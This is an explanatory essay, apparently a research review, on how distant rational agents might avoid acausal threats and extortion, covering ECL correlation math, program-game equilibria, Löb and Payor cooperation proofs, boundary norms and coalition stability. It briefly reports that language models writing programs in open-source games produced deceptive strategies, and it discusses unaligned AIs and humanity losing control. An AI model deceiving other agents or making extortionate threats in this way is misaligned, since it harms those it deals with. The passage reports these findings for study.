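Treutlein proves that if players' choices are independent, their only dependency equilibria are Nash equilibria, in which each player pursues her own values in her own region. If choices are correlated, the size of the population can matter. In one of his examples, a player can defect, producing 3 units for her own values, or cooperate, producing 2 units for her own values and 2 for those of another type. Any other player is equally likely to be of either type. With one other player, each gets an average of 4 if everyone cooperates and 4.5 if everyone defects, so cooperation can't be an equilibrium. With ten others, the averages are 22 and 18, so cooperation can be an equilibrium. (Treutlein describes this as a game of ten players, but his figures fit ten others.) The unit a player gives up in her own region matters less as more players contribute.

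Most agents in a large universe may not reason about correlations. Treutlein's model therefore divides each type into cooperators, whose choices are correlated, and others, whose choices are independent of theirs. In a large population, the overall share of cooperators doesn't affect whether cooperation is worthwhile. If only one in a thousand agents with Alice's values is a cooperator, and the same is true of agents with Bob's values, Alice's decision is the same as if they were all cooperators. The other agents would continue to make threats whatever she did. A rule against threats could therefore be rational for a small minority without making threats rare.

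Differences between the groups do matter, because when Alice abstains, agents who share her values also become more likely to abstain, and each threat they give up loses $700 that would have served those values. In a large population, ρ in the condition above therefore becomes her correlation with agents who could threaten her values divided by her correlation with agents who share them. If half of the agents with her values are cooperators but only a tenth of those with Bob's are, this ratio is 0.2. With equal exposure, she would then do better to make the threat, because her abstention is mainly evidence that agents who share her values are giving up threats.

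DiGiovanni thinks this ratio is plausibly low, so he doubts that ECL can guide the actions of humans and early AI systems, and probably those of advanced superintelligences too. This objection is stronger against abstaining from threats than against some other kinds of cooperation. In the earlier trade between a suffering reducer and an art lover, any ratio above 1/100 was enough. In the threat illustration, the target saves only four times what the threatener gives up, so with equal exposure the ratio must exceed 1/4.

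At the other extreme, Oesterheld considers agents whose choices are perfectly correlated. Each can produce *x* units for her own values, or *y* units for each of *k* randomly chosen cooperators. If everyone chooses to help others, each receives *ky* on average, so they should help one another whenever *ky* exceeds *x*. An agent's own values get no priority. Such an agent would give up a threat worth $700 to her if doing so saved one of the others $2,800.

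An agent that keeps making threats in the hope that everyone else will abstain should expect others to make the same exception for themselves. Oesterheld discusses a similar hope with the example of Dennis, who would like the rational policy to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Nobody else has a reason to favor Dennis, but they have similar reasons to favor themselves.

Oesterheld also doubts that agents could benefit by modifying themselves to do the opposite of what others do. An agent who doesn't correlate with the others can simply defect, while one who does would have to expect them to modify themselves too. Large groups also can't have a strong negative correlation on average, though they can have a strong positive one. If *n* agents each choose between two options, the average covariance between their choices can't fall below −1/(4(*n* − 1)). For 1,001 agents, this minimum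 is −0.00025, while the maximum is 0.25.

### When other values seem rare

The gains from cooperation shrink as agents become less confident that others have different values. Treutlein uses the Nash bargaining solution to calculate how fast they shrink when two types of agents divide their resources between their own values and each other's. He compares returns that grow with the square root of the resources invested to returns that grow with the logarithm. Logarithmic returns diminish faster, so a small investment in a neglected value does relatively more good.

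The table gives the gains from his formulas as a percentage of what each type could achieve alone. The last column shows what each type would gain per agent if both groups in the threat illustration gave up threats.

| Belief that another agent has the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic returns, a billion units | Ending threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
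| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% | $1,050 |
| 25% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% | $175 |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% | −$350 |

With square-root returns, the gains fall roughly with the square of the belief, because help from the other type is worth less when that type is rarer, and each type also gives the other less. Treutlein credits Armstrong with noticing this "double decrease". With logarithmic returns and vast resources, an agent that gives away a small share sacrifices little and helps the recipient a lot, so trade remains worthwhile even when the other type is fairly rare.

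Ending threats differs from dividing resources because the agents in the illustration must give up every threat or none, even when the gains are small. They therefore lose by abstaining if their belief is below 20%. Letting both groups give up the same fraction of their threats wouldn't help, because it would reduce the gains and losses in proportion.

### Agents who are safe from threats

If nobody can threaten anything an agent values, τ is zero and correlation gives her no reason to abstain. Alice can own a button and still have a reason to abstain, because other agents with buttons could threaten things she cares about, and their choices probably resemble hers more than their targets' choices do. She lacks this reason only if her values are safe elsewhere too, as they would be if she cared only about her own well-defended region, which distant agents could not harm.

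Agents can also be hard to threaten because their goals need to be met in only one place. Oesterheld mentions an agent who wants at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, to exist somewhere in the universe. She would not mind if a threatener destroyed one proof, as long as another survived. In a large universe she might be almost impossible to threaten, though she could still threaten others.

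An updateless agent can have a reason to abstain even if she knows that she is safe. Suppose every agent can make one threat, but only half of all agents have values that others can threaten. Each vulnerable agent then faces two threats on average. If one agent's abstention makes the others 50 percentage points more likely to abstain, an agent who doesn't know whether she is vulnerable expects to gain

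0.5 × $2,800 − $700 = $700

by abstaining. If she learns that she is vulnerable, her expected gain rises to $2,100. If she learns that she is safe, she expects to lose $700. An ordinary evidential reasoner who is safe therefore makes the threat, while an updateless one keeps to the policy that was best before she knew.

Oesterheld defends this kind of reasoning with a case called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would pay after tails. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but someone who has already seen tails can only lose by paying, and the safe threatener is in the same position as that person.

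In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Gloor sees the appeal of updateless compromise but doubts that it works for ECL. In his example, two brothers sharing a pizza might agree, before they know who will be hungrier, that the hungrier one should get more. In ECL, however, agents may never have been so uncertain about their positions. Even someone who has thought little about it probably has a rough idea of whether her values will benefit from such a compromise. If she commits because she expects to benefit, her commitment is poor evidence that agents with worse prospects will commit too.

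The threat illustration has the same problem. An agent who gives herself a probability *v* of being vulnerable expects to gain 2,800*v* − 700 dollars by committing to abstain from threats. If *v* is below 25%, she would rather not commit. Agents who suspect from the start that they are safe would therefore not commit, and those who did could not count on them to abstain.

### Trades between unequal groups

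A safe threatener might still give up her threats if she received something else in return. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* examines trades between agents who face very different decisions. Alice and Bob have different options, so it is often unclear what her choice implies about his. Finnveden suggests describing Alice's choice more abstractly, as a decision to look for a joint policy that specifies what every participant does. Each participant should expect the policy to serve her values better than simply pursuing them would, and it should be efficient, fair and easy to coordinate on. This reasoning doesn't refer to Alice's particular position, so her decision to follow it can be evidence that agents in other positions follow it too.

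In one of his examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send her any amount. Each thinks that taking part makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to do so. Alice benefits on average if the deal is for Bob to send more than $2, and Bob benefits on average if the amount is less than $2.50. At $2.33, each expects to gain about 17 cents.

To generalize this, let *l*(A) be what Alice loses by doing her part and *g*(A) what she gains if Bob does his, and define *l*(B) and *g*(B) in the same way for Bob. Let *c*(A, B) be how much more likely Alice thinks Bob is to take part if she does, and *c*(B, A) the reverse. Alice benefits if *c*(A, B) *g*(A) > *l*(A), and Bob benefits if *c*(B, A) *g*(B) > *l*(B). If one of them can scale a contribution up or down, a deal that benefits both exists when

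*c*(A, B) *c*(B, A) × [*g*(A) *g*(B)] / [*l*(A) *l*(B)] > 1.

In a large population, each agent must also count what her values lose when others who share them take part. Let *c*(A, A) and *c*(B, B) be the correlations within the two groups. The condition becomes

[*c*(A, B) *c*(B, A)] / [*c*(A, A) *c*(B, B)] × [*g*(A) *g*(B)] / [*l*(A) *l*(B)] > 1.

Finnveden illustrates the difference with Alice, who wants only paperclips, and Bob, who wants only staples. Alice can make six staples by giving up one paperclip, while Bob can make one paperclip by giving up one staple. If they are the only two agents and the correlation between them is 10 percentage points, the left side of the first condition is 0.06, so they can't both benefit. If there are many agents of each kind, with correlations of 10 points between the groups and 20 within them, the left side of the second condition is 1.5. A deal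 is now possible because Alice's certain loss in her own region is negligible, and the losses from others like her also depend on an imperfect correlation.

The formula divides each agent's gain by her own loss, so agents with different values can use it without a common unit of utility. They still need to know a lot about one another. Finnveden assumes that everyone within a group is in the same situation and that the relevant quantities are common knowledge, though he is optimistic that the opportunity would survive some variation.

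In the threat illustration, each side gains four times what it loses, so the second factor is 16. If the two groups are in the same position, both can benefit when the correlation between them is more than a quarter of the correlation within each group. The formula doesn't include group size, because a deal can be lopsided enough to make up for a difference in size.

For example, suppose there are three agents with Alice's values for every one with Bob's, each agent can make one threat against the other group, and the correlation between the groups is half as strong as within them. If everyone gave up threats, Alice's group would lose $2,100 for each agent in Bob's group. Avoiding threats from Bob's group would be worth $2,800 to it, but the weaker correlation reduces this to $1,400, which is less than the loss. Both groups would benefit if Bob's gave up all its threats and Alice's gave up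 half, but that would not be a no-threat norm.

Beliefs about group size can also prevent a deal. Finnveden points out that agents who update on their own existence may rationally conclude that their kind is common. If each group thought it made up 85% of the population, each would expect to gain $420 per agent from ending threats but lose $595, even with perfect correlation. Both would keep making threats even if the groups were actually the same size.

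More troublingly, the formula implies that if Alice's group is completely safe from threats, Bob's group must offer something else in return for not being threatened, because it has no threats to give up. Suppose Bob's group can help Alice's values at a cost of $1 for every $1 of benefit. If the correlation between the groups is 60% as strong as the correlation within them, both groups would benefit if Bob's group provided between about $1,167 and $1,680 of help for each threat that Alice's group gave up. If the correlation between them is 50% as strong or less, no amount of help would benefit both groups.

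This arrangement would prevent the harm, but Bob's group would be paying Alice's group for its power to threaten, and paying more than the $1,000 Alice's group would otherwise have demanded. Bob's group appears to benefit only because the calculation takes a world with threats as the default. If it compared the arrangement with a world without threats, it would have no reason to pay. Correlated reasoning between unequal agents could therefore produce something closer to protection money than to a norm against threats, unless the agents already refused to treat threats as the default.

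### Rules of thumb about harming others

Actual agents could estimate few of these quantities. In CLR's essay, Gloor therefore recommends cooperation heuristics, simple rules that approximate what an ideal compromise would require. His example is to benefit other cooperators' values when you can help considerably and give up little, and to avoid hurting those values when you would gain comparatively little. Oesterheld gives a similar rule for helping others, and his idea of being nice to other value systems includes giving up opportunities to exploit them.

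Gloor's rule against causing harm would cover a threat that gains $700 and costs its target $2,800, provided that agents consider the gain small compared with the loss. It would not clearly cover extorting money from people who are sure to pay, because the threatener then gains as much as the target loses. Banning all threats would require another reason, such as the difficulty of knowing in advance who will pay.

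Avoiding threats has a practical advantage over helping. To help distant agents, Alice has to work out what they value. Gloor suggests concentrating on value systems that one knows well, which leaves obscure values with less help. But to make a threat, Alice must already know that somebody values its target, so she always knows enough to refrain from making it.

Avoiding wasteful threats also takes less impartiality than full cooperation does. Oesterheld argues that cooperators should all maximize the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. Treutlein proves that they must maximize the same weighted sum to reach the Pareto frontier, but he warns that choosing the weights by standardizing everyone's utility function can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a compromise. In the threat illustration, Alice would stop making threats if she cared about Bob's money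 more than a quarter as much as her own. Agents who disagreed about the right weights could therefore still agree to give up the most destructive threats.

Gloor thinks the main danger in following heuristics is "superrationalizing", or following a different rule from the one you think you are following. In his example, people with popular goals think only crudely about what others value and expect everyone else to do the same. That would benefit them, because crude reasoning favors popular goals. But people with unusual goals don't share this reason for being crude, so the first group may not get the benefits they expect.

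A threatener could make the same mistake. Suppose Alice makes no threats except for sufficiently important causes, and thinks of this as a strict rule. If she adopted the exception because she has such a cause and a button, her actual rule is closer to making threats when they serve her purposes. She should then expect similar agents to make threats for causes they consider important, including some she would find worthless.

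## Why agents might settle on this norm rather than another

Agents who want to follow the same rule about threats as similar agents elsewhere still have to work out which rule that is. A no-threat norm is one candidate, but a rule under which threateners make demands and targets give in can be just as stable once everyone follows it.

### Two stable arrangements in one game

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. Suppose Alice and Bob play Baumann's version of the button example as a program game. Alice's program determines whether she presses the button, and Bob's determines whether he pays her $1,000. Payoffs are listed with Alice's first.

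| | Bob keeps his money | Bob pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice leaves the button alone** | $10,000, $10,000 | $11,000, $9,000 |
| **Alice presses it** | $9,500, $0 | $10,500, $0 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice can secure $10,000 by leaving the button alone. Bob can secure nothing, because she can always press it. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, meaning a theorem about which payoffs equilibria can support. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate it. Some equilibrium produces a given set of payoffs if and only if the players could produce them by acting independently and no player gets less than the others could force on her. Both of these arrangements qualify:

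| | Alice's program | Bob's program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat-free** | Never presses | Never pays | $10,000, $10,000 |
| **Extortionate** | Leaves the button alone if Bob submits the program in this row, and otherwise presses | Pays if Alice submits the program in this row, and otherwise doesn't | $11,000, $9,000 |

Neither player can gain by switching programs in either row. In the extortionate arrangement, Alice would lose Bob's payment if she switched, and Bob would lose everything if he did.

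The theorem even allows inefficient arrangements. For example, Bob could pay while Alice still pressed the button a fifth of the time, leaving her with $10,900 and him with $7,200 on average. Both would prefer that she never pressed it, but neither could do better by changing only their own program.

If Alice submits the extortionate program and Bob the threat-free one, she presses the button and he loses everything. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the general danger that each player may choose an equilibrium slightly better for itself, and the combination of their choices may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

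Extortion is an equilibrium here only because the programs can respond to each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that receive a belief about the other program instead of its code. If that belief is the same whatever the other player submits, the players are in effect playing the ordinary game. Alice would then not press the button, since pressing it costs her $500 whatever Bob does, and Bob would keep his money. More transparency made more cooperation possible in the study's prisoner's dilemma experiments, but in the button game it makes extortion possible. Distant agents who know almost nothing about one another may therefore avoid extortion without any norm, and the choice of norm matters most for agents who can predict one another well.

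### Checking a program by simulation or proof

The extortionate programs compare code, so a trivial difference can bring them into conflict. If Bob's program had one extra space, Alice's would press the button even though his was about to pay. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that programs with different owners may need different code. Agents with different values may too, so they would have to check how another agent behaves, regardless of how its program is written.

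A program can check by running the other program, but if each begins by running the other, neither finishes. Oesterheld's solution for the prisoner's dilemma is a program that cooperates outright with 1% probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates without simulating further, and the process ends.

In a three-player game, a program that simulates another player and sees it defect may have no way to distinguish an unprovoked defection from punishment of someone else. Cooper and colleagues solve this with programs that share a source of random numbers, and they prove a folk theorem for them. Without shared random numbers, they prove one for games in which each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from the players. Treutlein assumes that distant agents' utilities have this form, so simulation would still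 leave such agents with many possible arrangements.

Alternatively, a program can try to prove something about the other program. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies agents that can read each other's code. One of its programs, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the proof system is sound, DupocBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so no program can exploit it.

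Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each waits for a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, by which a system that can prove "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true" can also prove *x*. Let *x* be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a short enough proof of *x* existed, both programs would find it and cooperate. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove *x*. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate.

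The original theorem ignores limits on the length of proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version for agents with limited memory and processing speed. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized this kind of reasoning in Lean 4, a proof-checking program. But the method requires programs simple enough to prove things about, and Cooper and colleagues note that proving things about a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

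### Payor's lemma

Payor's lemma, which Critch uses to explain how agents could reach a norm by separate reflection, offers a shorter route to the same kind of cooperation. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in a group keeps the no-threat norm, with ☐ again meaning "it is provable that". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls a group trustworthy if ☐*x* → *x*, meaning that the group will do *x* if it can prove that it will. Suppose each agent has a policy of keeping the norm if it can prove that the group is trustworthy in this sense. The lemma states that if the system can prove ☐(☐*x* → *x*) → *x*, it can prove *x*. The derivation has six steps:

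1. *x* → (☐*x* → *x*). If the group keeps the norm, it is trustworthy. This is true by logic alone.
2. ☐*x* → ☐(☐*x* → *x*). If the group provably keeps the norm, it is provably trustworthy. This follows from step 1, because the consequences of provable statements are provable too.
3. ☐(☐*x* → *x*) → *x*. If the group is provably trustworthy, it keeps the norm. This is the assumption about the agents' policies.
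4. ☐*x* → *x*. The group is trustworthy, by steps 2 and 3.
5. ☐(☐*x* → *x*). The group is provably trustworthy, because step 4 is itself a proof.
6. *x*. The group keeps the norm, by steps 3 and 5.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses the lemma to prove that three agents, each with its own proof system, cooperate. The argument takes about six lines, while one that starts by proving Löb's theorem takes about 18.

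The lemma applies to any *x*, so the same six steps would show that extortion occurs if every agent had a policy of playing its part once it could prove that the group was trustworthy about extortion. A commenter on *Comparing Payor and Loeb* compares the lemma to an assurance contract, in which people promise to fund a project if enough others do. The contract ensures that the project is funded if enough people sign, but they still have to decide whether it deserves the money. The commenter warns that if *x* is bad, acting on a belief in *x* is a harmful kind of fatalism. Bob should therefore not adopt a policy of paying just because it would be self-consistent.

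Distant agents also can't read one another's code, so they have to reason about what other agents are probably like. According to *Comparing Payor and Loeb*, cooperation based on Löb's theorem works poorly under uncertainty and can fail when one agent uses a slightly stronger proof system than another. Payor's lemma may be easier to adapt. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* offers a proof of a version with probabilities but doesn't confirm that its assumptions are reasonable.

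### Norms as focal points

In *acausal normalcy*, Critch argues that agents should look for rules that many others would also find, instead of negotiating with one imagined partner at a time. He gives three reasons:

- Simulating a partner is expensive. An argument about what both sides would accept is cheaper.
- Producing something that many distant civilizations value can earn rewards from all of them at once, whereas a bilateral trade satisfies only one partner.
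- Civilizations also influence what the others come to value or tolerate, so they can support general norms as well as make trades.

A thousand value systems form 499,500 pairs, each of which might need its own terms, but one norm could cover them all. A norm also has to be easy to find. Critch expects nearly everyone to prefer norms that civilizations can discover in the time available to them.

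Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries. He defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of physical or abstract space, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence, a firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Critch contrasts a rule to ask before entering someone's home with a rule to copy each season's fashions. The first concerns a separation that anyone can notice, so someone who reflects on it can easily imagine many others reflecting on it too. On a cosmic scale, the corresponding rule would be that aliens should get our consent in some form before visiting Earth.

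Critch emphasizes arguments that each agent can check, while ECL relies on correlated choices. The two can work together, because if Alice reasons her way to a norm, that is some evidence that agents who think like her reach it too.

Other readers doubted that boundaries deserve a special place, and one suggested that satisfying preferences is a simpler idea. People strongly prefer that strangers stay out of their homes, and care much less what strangers wear. But preferences are harder for distant agents to discover than physical separations. A rule based on preferences would also have to settle what to do when someone strongly objects to what others do in private.

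### From boundaries to threats

Critch doesn't explain how respect for boundaries would rule out threats, but the button example suggests an argument. Alice's button destroys money in Bob's possession without his consent, and one of Critch's examples of the norm is that a company shouldn't have unfettered access to another company's bank accounts. If Alice follows the norm, she will never press the button, whether or not Bob pays. If Bob can verify that she follows it, he has no reason to pay, and she has no reason to threaten him.

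Boundaries would also supply the default that any definition of a threat needs. Alice could not claim that pressing the button every evening is the default, because each press would already violate the norm. A buyer who walks away from a supplier does not cross a boundary, so ordinary haggling would still be allowed.

However, the argument has three gaps:

- **Consent:** Bob might agree to hand over $1,000 to save the rest. The norm has to say that consent doesn't count if the other side obtained it by proposing to cross a boundary.
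- **Targets:** a rule about crossing boundaries restrains Alice but doesn't tell Bob to refuse. If some agents ignore the rule, he may still do better to pay them, which encourages more threats.
- **Distant harm:** an acausal threatener destroys something in her own region that a distant target values. She never enters the target's region, and a strict rule about boundaries might even protect her right to do as she likes in her own.

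The last gap is the most serious for the conjecture because it concerns the threats that agents without contact could make. Another of Critch's examples may help to fill it. He suggests that if you open your mind to someone and let them affect your beliefs, they should give you beliefs that are true and helpful. A distant threat can influence Bob only if he models Alice and takes her intentions into account, so one could say that she abuses this openness by threatening him. But this extends the idea of a boundary well beyond skins and fences, and distant agents may not all extend it in the same way.

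A more direct rule would concern the harm itself. A commenter on Critch's post mentions an argument from *Project Lawful*, a work of online fiction, that agents would probably coordinate to avoid pessimizing the utility function of anyone they coordinate with. Pessimizing a utility function means making things as bad as possible by its standards. The agents might also act to stop others from doing so. This rule would cover harm in the threatener's own region. It may also be a focal point, because the worst possible outcome stands out more than a moderately bad one.

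If agents took the rule literally, it would be easy to get around. Alice could threaten to destroy $9,900 of Bob's money instead of all $10,000, and he would still rather pay her $1,000. A broader rule against making things much worse for others would need a threshold, and agents would have to settle on the same one. Even the narrow rule is hard to apply between agents with exactly opposed values, since doing well by one agent's standards means doing badly by the other's. The narrow rule also protects only agents who take part in the coordination.

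### Merging values instead of adopting norms

Wei Dai raised the alternative of civilizations merging their utility functions, which would leave them no reason to extort one another. For example, a merged agent that cared equally about Alice's money and Bob's would never spend $500 to destroy $10,000.

The agents' exposure to the exploitation that Critch warns of would depend on how they merge. They could add their utility functions together or multiply their gains, as the Nash bargaining solution does, and each method can be exploited in a different way. Suppose Alice and Bob merge by addition, and Alice first modifies herself to value every dollar ten times as much. The merged agent would then give her all $20,000. Multiplication removes this problem, because the result doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utility function. But the gains depend on the disagreement point, so Alice can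 raise what she gets to $14,750 by committing to press the button if they fail to merge.

Agents would therefore need some rule about exaggeration and threats before they could safely merge. They might also have to bargain over many weights, since, as another commenter notes, a weighted sum of *n* utility functions has *n* − 1 free parameters. Critch adds that agents would have to check that no group of civilizations could merge in opposition and overthrow the result. His reply gives a reason to expect norms about boundaries to come before merging, though it doesn't rule out an eventual merger.

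### Who the norm would protect

Wei Dai also suggests that most of the participants might be unaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals differ from those their makers intended. He considers it very likely that humanity will lose control to AI, and sees no reason to think humanity unusual. This would make it even harder to work out what the participants collectively value, and norms that seem obvious to beings with skins and homes might not occur to them.

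Agents might settle on a norm of respecting boundaries because any agent with its own memory and resources has some separation from others to protect. But understanding a boundary doesn't give an agent a reason to respect it. One commenter expects the most powerful participants to be aggressive expanders, because such agents would acquire the most resources. Critch strongly suspects that acausal norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey automatically.

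Vladimir Nesov grants that such norms can probably be worked out, but doubts they would help a civilization that is only beginning to deal with powerful minds. He compares the wider community to a jungle whose inhabitants may have reached an equilibrium. Their norms maintain that equilibrium, but an unprepared explorer can still be eaten. Critch agrees that the norms may not save humanity, and had not claimed they would.

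Nesov's point applies to threats as well. If established agents refrain from threats because each could harm the others, a newcomer who can't harm anyone lacks that protection. A norm that protected everyone regardless of power would avoid this, but strong agents would have to find it more natural than one that protected only established agents. They might if they weren't sure how strong they were compared with others, or had to choose a policy before finding out.

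### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Even impartial agents may favor different norms. Suppose Alice and Bob both accept the egalitarian rule, which maximizes the smaller of their two gains. If Bob measures gains from a world without threats, any payment leaves him with a loss, so under the rule he should pay nothing. Suppose Alice instead measures gains from the outcome in which she presses the button. Without a payment, she gains $500 and Bob gains $10,000. With one, she gains $1,500 and he gains $9,000, so the rule favors the payment because the smaller gain is higher. If each acts on their own result, Bob refuses to pay and Alice presses the button.

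*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) tests how learning agents cope with disagreements of this kind. In one of its games, two players gain only if they choose the same option. One option gives the larger total and the other a more equal division. The agents trained separately and then played each other. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, where only one outcome counts as cooperation, they usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse with partners trained on the same idea of fairness, and much worse with partners trained on a different one. In a more complex game, some agents mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

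This was an early experiment with small, simple learners that knew each other's rewards. More recent work has tested far more capable systems. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that could read their opponents' code, and found cooperative, deceptive and purely payoff-maximizing strategies. Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics, an evolutionary model in which strategies that earn more than average spread. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation. This is encouraging for agents who already agree on what cooperation means, but Alice and Bob do not.

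Stastny and colleagues improved their results by giving each agent a set of acceptable fairness rules instead of one. An agent that noticed its partner following a different rule picked again from its own set before considering punishment, so coordination failed only if the two sets had no rule in common. This flexibility reduces the risk that a threat is carried out, but if one agent accepts two rules and its partner accepts only one of them, they end up following the partner's rule. If Bob accepts either the no-threat norm or the extortionate rule, and Alice accepts only the extortionate rule, Bob pays. If Alice accepts either and Bob accepts only the no-threat norm, she leaves him alone.

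## Coalitions and the punishment of threateners

Agents who agree on a no-threat norm may later have reasons to abandon it. A group might leave the general compromise and cooperate only among its members, or a single agent might accept other agents' help while making threats. The others could punish that agent, but punishment deters by threatening harm, which the norm forbids.

### Groups that do better on their own

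In a bargaining game, a single refusal ends the negotiation and leaves everyone at the disagreement point. Treutlein argues that in ECL, any group of agents can instead ignore the others and compromise among themselves. An outcome is coalitionally stable if no group can make all its members better off by leaving. The core is the set of stable outcomes.

Some games have an empty core. For example, suppose three people divide $300 by majority vote. However they divide it, two of them together get at most $200, and those two can vote to split the full $300 between themselves instead.

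In other games the core contains outcomes, but the usual bargaining rules don't select any of them. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players each choose one of three options. The table lists what each option contributes to players 1, 2 and 3, in that order. Each player's payoff is the sum of what the three players' chosen options contribute to that player.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
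|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Player 2** | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Player 3** | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone chooses option 1 and gets 3. With this as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67. The players reach these payoffs if players 1 and 2 choose option 3 two thirds of the time and option 2 otherwise, while player 3 always chooses option 1.

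But players 1 and 2 can get 5 each by always choosing option 2, whatever player 3 does, so they have a reason to leave the full bargain. Player 3 gains the most from it while contributing nothing to the others. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fails in the same way. One stable outcome is (5, 5, 3), in which players 1 and 2 cooperate with each other and player 3 gets no more than in the Nash equilibrium.

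Agents in a large universe may often form coalitions. In CLR's essay on cooperation heuristics, Gloor describes clusters of value systems that each favor a shared project. He argues that a larger compromise isn't always better, because each new participant reduces the share of attention that the others receive, and it takes more work to figure out how best to help three hundred value systems than three. This is a stronger reason to limit whom one helps than to limit whom one refrains from threatening, since refraining takes little attention. However, agents who get nothing from outsiders have less to lose by threatening them.

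### Losing from other agents' cooperation

A group can also harm outsiders without threatening anyone, as another of Treutlein's examples shows.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 5, 0, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| **Player 2** | 0, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| **Player 3** | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If everyone chooses option 1, the payoffs are (5, 5, 15). Player 3 does well because the others' separate projects happen to benefit player 3 too. If players 1 and 2 both choose option 2 instead, to pursue a goal they share, they get 8 each and player 3 gets 5.

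If players 1 and 2 chose option 3, the payoffs would be (6, 6, 17), and all three players would be better off than in the Nash equilibrium. But players 1 and 2 would rather get 8 each, and player 3 has nothing to offer them. They can get 8 each only by both choosing option 2, which leaves player 3 with at most 5. So no stable outcome gives everyone at least their Nash equilibrium payoff. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point.

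By the counterfactual test, players 1 and 2 aren't threatening player 3, though player 3 loses 10 compared with the Nash equilibrium and might call this a threat. They would choose option 2 even if they knew that player 3 would never give them anything. A norm that forbade this choice would stop them from cooperating with each other. A norm against threats therefore protects agents from extortion, but not from losing benefits that they used to get by luck.

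### Stability without threats

A group's gain from leaving a compromise depends on how the others respond. A standard version of the core, the α-core, assumes that they respond in the way that is worst for the group, even if this also hurts them. It is the largest of the cores that Treutlein considers, because a harsh response makes leaving less attractive. Threats can therefore help keep groups from leaving a compromise, but agents with a norm against threats could not use them.

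In Baumann's version of the button example, the stable outcomes depend on what Bob can assume Alice would do without an agreement. If he has to assume the worst, he can't count on keeping any of his $10,000, so every payment from nothing to $10,000 is in the α-core. If he can assume that she won't harm him at her own expense, he can count on keeping all of it, and the only stable outcome is that he pays nothing. The second calculation assumes that Alice refrains from threats, so it doesn't explain why she would.

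Treutlein proves in Theorem 65 that a version of the core without threats is never empty if utilities are additively separable, as in his model of ECL. In this version, agents outside a group may form coalitions and choose any compromise that is Pareto optimal for the members. The group assumes they will respond in whichever of these ways is worst for it, but not that anyone will harm it for leverage.

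The proof shows that the whole group can match what smaller groups offer. Suppose that each pair among three players has a plan that would secure a certain payoff for each member, and that each player would get the same payoff in either of her pairs. All three can instead stay together and each split her time equally between her two plans. Player 1 then gets half the contributions from her plan with player 2 and half from her plan with player 3. When players 2 and 3 follow the plan they made with each other, they still give her at least the worst contribution she would have assumed from an outsider. Her total is therefore at least what either pair could have secured for her.

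The same averaging works for larger collections of coalitions if one can weight them so that, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. A theorem Scarf published in 1967 then guarantees a stable outcome. The argument doesn't apply to the majority vote, because a player's payoff there depends on who votes together and isn't a sum of separate contributions.

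Treutlein uses this result to propose a disagreement point without threats. Let *u*(*j*, *j*) be what player *j* contributes to her own values, and *A*(*i*, *j*) the least that player *i* would contribute to them under any Pareto optimal compromise in any coalition that includes *i*. Her disagreement payoff is then

*d*(*j*) = max *u*(*j*, *j*) + Σ *A*(*i*, *j*),

where the sum covers all the other players. This gives (3, 3, 3) in the first table and (5, 5, 5) in the second. In the second, player 3 can count on 5 from option 1 but not on the 10 that came from the others' separate projects. Any player could secure her disagreement payoff by leaving alone, so every stable outcome gives her at least that much. Unlike the Nash equilibrium, this disagreement point can never rule out all the stable outcomes.

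Treutlein suggests that it also leads to a stable bargaining solution, but the Nash bargaining solution calculated from it is unstable in both of his examples. In the first example, the disagreement point is unchanged, so players 1 and 2 still get 4.33 instead of 5. In the second, the solution is (7, 7, 11), and players 1 and 2 can still get 8 each by leaving. Agents who wanted a stable compromise would have to choose directly among the outcomes in the core.

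### Is punishing a threatener a threat?

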